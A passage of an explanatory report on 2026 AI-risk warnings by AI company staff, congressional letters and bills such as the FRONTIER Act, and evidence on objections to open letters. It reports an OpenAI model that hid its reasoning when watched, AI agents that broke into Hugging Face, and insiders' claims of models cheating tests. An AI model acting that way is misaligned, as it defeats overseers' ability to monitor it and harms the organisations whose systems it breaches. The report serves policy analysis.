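Readers cannot tell who the sources were, how many worked at each company, or which tests they had seen. The two dozen sources are also a tiny share of the companies' thousands of employees. Their anonymity is understandable, since American law does little to protect staff who take confidential information to a reporter. But the anonymity makes the report much weaker evidence of staff opinion than the July list, whose organisers had checked signers' work addresses.

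Some of the claims have support elsewhere. The outside testers who examined OpenAI's Astra had found that it wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading. There is also public evidence of the unreleased models' abilities. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, and other mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model. But outsiders would need the companies' own test records to check the claims about control. The embedded evaluators whom both companies had promised in September would be the obvious people to examine those records.

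Neither company denied the problem in the answers Mills published. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the release of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even at a cost, and mentioned that it had delayed the early training of a recent model. The spokesperson added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This is a good objection to the remedy some insiders preferred, as the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face had shown.

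Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, along with the training measures in his second essay on pacing. Scripps News reports that the company was also moving technical staff to safety and security projects. The pause fits the worries Mills had reported, and employees may have argued for it, but Amodei is not known to have credited them.

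### What members of Congress cited in September

Coxon's post appeared shortly before Congress recessed until after the November elections. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) wrote that several bipartisan efforts to regulate AI had begun in the week after current and former staff spoke out. He also thought the warnings had revived older proposals, including Ted Lieu's bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems.

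Most of the lawmakers' letters relied on the incidents. On 15 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House, led by the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, wrote to House leaders asking them to take up AI legislation immediately. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, they pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and called the incidents "warning shots". They complained that OpenAI had taken about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face (Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had put the delay at nearly two weeks). They concluded that Congress could not rely on the companies' own tests, or on companies choosing which incidents to report.

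Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked Senate leaders for a vote on their bill. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt that such agents could damage the country's computer systems. Hawley was also leading an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. FedScoop reported that the inquiry also covered allegations about AI's risks, so it may have drawn on evidence from both the break-in and the allegations.

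Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked on 9 September for a bipartisan select committee on AI, to begin work in the next Congress. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on 24 September. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reports that Luján wanted the new committee to coordinate the many existing committees and build expertise. Luján cited the July break-ins and tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models had taken unauthorised actions involving real people and organisations. He also cited warnings from AI researchers and developers, which he said deserved "full attention and serious examination", but added that Congress should not assume every prediction would come true.

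On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI (2026) and the other signers argued that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" together required a strong response. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent evaluations of both models and their development. The signers included Encode AI, which had helped to organise the July statement, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who signed "A Right to Warn".

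Lawmakers understandably preferred to cite incidents. On 14 September, President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. A senator who cites the break-in can point to OpenAI's own admission instead of having to defend Hubinger's 10 per cent forecast.

The timing, however, fits the staff warnings better. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, about eight weeks before most of these letters, while Coxon's post appeared only days before them. Congress is normally away from Washington in August, which explains part of the gap. OpenAI and METR had also published detailed reports on the attack at the end of August, and Amodei had called for slower development on 12 September. Most plausibly, the warnings helped prompt members to act that week, and the incidents gave them concrete events to cite. The letters themselves are evidence only for the role of the incidents.

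The letters did not lead to a House vote on AI safeguards. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not "smother American innovation". Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and 106 colleagues asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson instead cancelled the last day of votes, so the recess began early.

### November and December

In November, two members of Congress responded directly to the employees' warnings. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who had introduced the House version of the superintelligence ban, on the Axios report. He urged his party to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority and said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until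 the following year when alarm was already so widespread.

Casar's suggestion would address the report's main weakness. At a hearing, members could ask witnesses which model they meant, what happened in the test and whether they had seen the result themselves. They could also ask the companies for the records. But the witnesses would take a considerable risk, because Congress had not passed the bill to protect AI staff who speak to it.

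In his Senate speech of 2 December, Sanders cited leading researchers who feared human extinction. Common Dreams reports that he also pointed to break-ins by AI agents, a reported rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email. He thought these might be the start of catastrophic breakdowns in critical infrastructure. The break-ins are well documented, but Sanders is not reported to have offered evidence that AI caused the disruptions. He also compared AI companies with restaurants, which health inspectors can close if the food makes customers ill.

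The table shows what each person or group is known to have cited.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they wanted | Staff or researchers cited | Incidents cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Hawley | An investigation | Allegations about AI's risks | Hugging Face break-in |
| 9 September | Gallego | A Senate select committee | None known | None known |
| 15 September | Ten House members | Immediate action on AI bills | None known | Disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta |
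| Mid-September | Hawley and Blumenthal | A vote on their bill | None known | Hacking by groups of agents |
| 16 September | ARI and other campaigners | Binding federal standards | "Whistleblower accounts" | The summer's incidents |
| 24 September | Luján | A Senate select committee | Researchers and developers | July break-ins and British tests |
| Late November | Casar | Oversight and a chance to hear from staff | Employees in the Axios report | None known |
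| Late November | Schatz | Action before the new year | General alarm, after the Axios report | None known |
| 2 December | Sanders | Safeguards from Congress | Leading AI researchers | Break-ins, cyberattacks and disrupted services |

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill that might have turned this attention into law predated the autumn's warnings. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. They later split it into separate bills for different committees. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the part on the most powerful models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the original co-sponsors. The July employee statement appeared five days later, so it cannot have caused the bill. The Hugging Face break-in is also unlikely to have prompted it, because OpenAI disclosed the break-in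 only two days before Obernolte introduced the bill.

The bill would put developers into tiers, with requirements that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and with what a system can do, according to Saxena. Companies that train frontier models would have to publish information about those models, write a plan for severe risks, disclose safety incidents and let outsiders review their work. Firms that only build products on somebody else's model would have the lightest duties. This is meant to avoid the complaint, made in the fight over SB 1047, that safety rules would crush start-ups.

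The government would license competing private organisations, or verifiers, to carry out the independent review. Each would judge whether a developer had adequately reduced catastrophic risk, and could choose its own methods. For example, one verifier might run trials with novices to test how much a model helps with biological weapons, and another might rely on expert reviewers. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, argues that competition would let methods improve faster than Congress could rewrite a law.

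The weakness is that competition can reward lenient verifiers as well as good ones. If developers choose their own verifiers, a lenient one will attract customers for as long as nothing goes wrong. Catastrophes are rare, so it might keep its licence for years. Frequent government checks would help, as would taking the choice away from developers. Even Fathom, which supported the bill, wanted the government to have more tools for making companies fix gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

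Licensed verifiers could also test some of the claims insiders made that autumn. To find out whether a model had been hiding its reasoning, they would need to examine it before release and see internal records. A review that began only when a product went on sale would miss the models that worried Mills's sources.

### Preemption and the two bills in December

The most contested part of the June draft was preemption, which would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI. For example, a state could have punished a landlord whose software discriminated against tenants, but it could not have required the developer to publish a safety plan before releasing the software. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would also have displaced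 a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarks.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted to avoid what their summary called a patchwork of state rules. A single national standard would save companies from complying with several slightly different laws and would also cover developers in states that have none. The federal text was stricter than California's SB 53 in one respect, since it required an independent audit and SB 53 does not.

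ARI and the other signers of the 16 September letter accepted a federal standard but wanted states to be free to exceed it. They warned Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Trahan's November rewrite, which would leave stricter state laws in force, would meet much of this objection, although somebody would still have to decide which law was stricter if, for example, a state demanded faster incident reports but no audits.

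The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House might vote in December on a package combining the act with other AI bills. Eleven of those other bills had cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Trahan was still revising the text in November, which suggests that it was not close to a final vote.

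Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems months before the summer's incidents and the July statement. The Senate numbers its bills in order of introduction, and their bill, S. 2938, falls between S. 1792, which Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, and S. 3741, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. In September the two senators cited the incidents when they asked for a vote, but there is no sign that they got one.

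Neither bill had become law by 2 December, when Sanders complained that Congress was letting companies develop AI without "even the most basic safeguards". Both bills and Grassley's whistleblower bill will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

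## Objections to the letters and research on their effects

Critics have made four general objections to the letters: that signers profit from sounding alarmed, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms AI already causes, that building AI doesn't give people special skill at predicting disasters, and that many signers keep building what they warn about. Two political scientists have run experiments to test the claim about distraction, and surveys and interviews give some evidence on the other three.

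### Profit from alarm

Critics see two ways in which signers might gain from being believed, which would be a reason to trust them a little less. A company whose leaders warn that AI could end civilisation also tells investors that its product is extraordinarily powerful. And if the warning leads to licences or audits, a large company can afford them more easily than a small rival can. On this view, lawmakers should treat the letters as advertising or lobbying.

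There is little evidence for the charge about small rivals, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047, which left small developers alone. The charge of advertising is harder to dismiss, especially for texts that committed the signers to nothing, such as the 2023 extinction statement. It is also somewhat plausible for the August 2026 letter on cyberattacks, because many of its signers sold protection against them. Some insiders accept that they invite suspicion. In interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in autumn 2026, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

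A financial interest in a claim does not make it false, but the views of people with less to gain can help test it. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, probably including few frontier company staff. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 10 per cent or more. Academics may also benefit when AI seems important, but they could make it seem important by promising new medicines instead of warning of extinction. The worry is therefore unlikely to be just marketing.

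Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but added that the risk from today's models was low. A sympathetic reader will find this honest, while a cynic may see an advertisement for a product that is safe now and will soon be immensely powerful. No evidence would satisfy a determined cynic, but costly actions are better evidence of sincerity than statements. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity to keep his right to criticise the company, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to promote it.

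### Distraction from present harms

The charge of distraction assumes that attention is limited, that talk of catastrophe uses some of it up, and that the public and lawmakers would otherwise have given it to biased software, deepfakes or lost jobs. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors argued along these lines in their reply to the pause letter. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* also urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords later called such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although its committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

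Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone similar across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

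The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | First experiment (3,000 Americans) | Second experiment (1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) | Third experiment (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
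| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If reading about existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, where participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

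This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, and it does not show how a legislature behaves. A participant could rate both dangers eight out of ten, but a Senate subcommittee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

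To test that argument, researchers could count hearings, research grants and newspaper articles about present harms before and after a letter, but they would have to separate the letter's effect from that of other events, such as the success of ChatGPT in 2023. In at least one case, concern about severe risks and concern about present harms helped each other. When Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in 2023, she also pressed for the EU's AI Act, which regulates present uses of AI, such as software that selects job applicants.

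Many people agree with the extinction statement, but polls do not show that it persuaded them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with its wording in July 2023, two months after its release. About 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did so in 2024. Nobody had asked the same question before the statement existed, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a survey in which 83 per cent of Americans wanted AI development to be regulated or slowed. That figure combines support for regulation with support for a slowdown, and someone who wants rules on deepfakes may not object to the pace of development.

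### Signatures as evidence

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have objected that building AI models doesn't make people especially good at forecasting a disaster. An expert's opinion is most valuable when the expert has a tested ability to answer the question. Weather forecasters develop that ability because they find out every day whether they were right. AI engineers soon learn whether a model works, but AI has never caused an extinction, so they have had no chance to practise predicting one. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, researchers who sign a warning of extinction are guessing, however many of them sign.

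Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She also gives its deadline as 2030, although Hubinger had said "within the next decade", so even a careful critic can misreport such a forecast.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes the related point that a scientific claim must be one that people can prove or disprove. The debate over engineered viruses illustrates the problem. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks an AI system would probably fail to make one, because every ingredient, temperature and step has to be right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter system could trick a person into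 doing the laboratory work. Xing can cite how often drug design fails, but no experiment can settle what a system that does not yet exist could do.

These critics are right about the percentages, but the letters also contain claims that insiders are well placed to judge. Staff at AI laboratories can see whether models cheat in tests and how much of the research the models now do. The July 2026 statement relied partly on claims about automated research, and the testing organisation METR later found some support for them in Anthropic's internal data. Lawmakers can take such claims seriously and still give little weight to anyone's estimate of extinction risk. People who call the danger negligible have no record of predicting extinctions either. Kapoor himself signed the June 2026 letter on DNA screening, which did not depend on predicting extinction.

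Forecasters can build a record on questions whose answers will eventually be known. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for precise predictions about AI and later scores their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. In its 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 per cent (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)). In 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. If other mathematicians confirm the proof, the first group will have been closer and would deserve more trust about the speed of AI progress, though not necessarily about extinction.

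A signature may not even show that the signer agrees with the letter. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer had not read the whole letter.

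Most of these signers wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Many of the signers were more worried about misinformation, fraud and concentrated power than about extinction, so it would be wrong to assume that all the letter's signers expected AI to destroy humanity. Their worries also make it hard to accuse them of ignoring present harms.

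The interviews show why some people signed, but they do not measure what the letter achieved. Struckman and Kupiec deliberately emailed nearly every early signer from MIT, and about three-quarters of the people they contacted did not contribute. The interviews took place after weeks of publicity, when signers could easily say they had mainly wanted attention. The paper was not peer reviewed. Signers of the extinction statement may have agreed more fully with their text, since it was only one sentence long.

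### Signers and the wider field

Researchers choose whether to sign an open letter, so a survey should give a better idea of what the whole field thinks. AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, respondents put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at a mean of 18.3 per cent. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

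The same researchers disagreed about what to do. Thirty-four per cent said slower development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent said faster and 29 per cent said the present pace. A letter that calls for a slowdown may therefore represent the views of about a third of the field. Far more of the researchers, 72 per cent, favoured more safety research, which the signers of the 2015 letter had wanted.

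Respondents were also more worried about other dangers than about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Forty-six per cent had substantial or extreme concern about that scenario, compared with 83 per cent for the spread of false information. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, since a researcher can think there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster and still worry more about something that is already happening.

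AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 people after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Of these respondents, 51 per cent put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. The share of everyone invited who held that view could range from about 4 per cent, if none of those who did not reply held it, to about 96 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey cannot show where in that range the true share falls.

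Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round of the survey because he thought many of the questions reflected an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many people who shared his view also declined, the results are too gloomy. AI Impacts defends the 2023 survey in its *FAQ* by pointing out that four versions of the question on extinction-like outcomes gave similar medians, of 5 or 10 per cent. This is a good answer to complaints about the exact wording, but it does not address the possible bias from people refusing to answer any version. The results may also be biased in the opposite direction, because such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting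 and Scenario Analysis*).

Wording mattered much more in the questions about timing. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. Any single number from such a survey therefore warrants caution.

The answers are also old for this field, since researchers gave them a year and a half before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer poll, which found in October 2026 that almost 40 per cent of 103 AI researchers wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. That is slightly more than AI Impacts' 34 per cent, but the question was different and the sample was far too small to show that opinion had changed.

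### Building what they warn about

Critics argue that anyone who really believed their work had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would stop doing it. Because many signers continue, these critics conclude that those signers either do not believe their own warnings or are too compromised to deserve a hearing.

The signers' best reply is that stopping helps only if nobody else takes over the work. Even Jacob Coxon, who resigned, described this competitive pressure. Safety researchers can also reply that their work reduces the danger. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, and told Palisade that he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the danger, SMARTmania reports. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Nanda's decision to stay and Ladish's decision to leave are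 both consistent with taking the danger seriously.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one in two. He said the companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. His criticism applies most strongly to chief executives, because they can change a company's plans, while an engineer who resigns can be replaced.

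AI executives who say they keep developing frontier models only because their rivals would do so anyway should welcome a law that binds every company. OpenAI did not in 2024, when it opposed California's SB 1047 and called for federal rules instead, though Congress was not close to passing any. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did better in November 2026, when he asked Congress for rules that would let officials block unsafe models, including his own company's.

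Palisade's interviews cannot show how common any of these attitudes is. Palisade recorded 22 people, whom it found through its own contacts, and published 12 of the interviews. It acknowledges that safety staff are over-represented. Some signers of the pause letter hoped it would make caution easier for companies. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, told Struckman and Kupiec that it gave companies "some cover". Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence would let a group of researchers get in their way.

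Hypocrisy would be a good reason to doubt a signer's promises but a weak reason to reject the warning, which can be true even if the signer doesn't act on it.

### Two counter-letters from 2023

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement appeared, BCS, the professional body formerly known as the British Computer Society, began inviting signatures for a reply. It published the letter on 18 July with more than 1,370 signatories, including company founders, chief executives and academics, according to Fortune (2023). The text in BCS's *The future of AI* begins by denying that AI is an existential threat and calls it a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". The signers wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards for AI jobs, with a code of conduct, international collaboration and properly funded regulation.

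Rashik Parmar, chief executive of BCS, said the letter showed that the British technology community did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords" (BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*). But the views of people who chose to sign don't establish what the whole community believes, and computing professionals have no more experience ruling out extinction than predicting it. As a professional body, BCS also stands to gain from new professional standards, so the charge of self-interest applies to it too. The recommendations were sensible, and a government could have adopted them whether or not it feared extinction.

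The BCS letter received press coverage, the lowest level on the scale of effects, but there is no clear sign that it changed policy. When Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute three months later, he quoted the extinction statement, not the BCS letter. The House of Lords later took a view closer to that of BCS, but there is no evidence that the letter influenced the Lords.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised the other counter-letter, which appeared in the week of the Bletchley Park summit. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* dealt more with who should control AI than with whether it might be dangerous. It called for openness, transparency and broad access, and said this "needs to be a global priority", wording close to that of the extinction statement. The signers accepted that people could abuse open models, but pointed out that people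 could abuse closed ones too. They called the idea that only tight corporate control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

They argued mainly that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. This is often true of ordinary software, because outsiders find flaws and the developer repairs them. The argument is less convincing for an open model that turns out to help with biological weapons, since nobody can recall the copies. Someone could still consistently have signed both this statement and the one on extinction if they feared the technology and also distrusted the few companies that control it.

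Mozilla lobbied steadily after the statement. Mark Surman, the president of its foundation, made a written submission to a Senate forum on 8 November, but the submission, *AI Insight Forum* (Surman (2023)), dealt with privacy and liability. In March 2024, during a Commerce Department consultation on open models, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" when considering whether to regulate the models' publication (Mozilla (2024)). That July the department recommended monitoring open models for the time being instead of restricting them. This was close to what Mozilla wanted, but many companies and researchers had argued for the same outcome, and the 2023 statement was at most a small part of that campaign.
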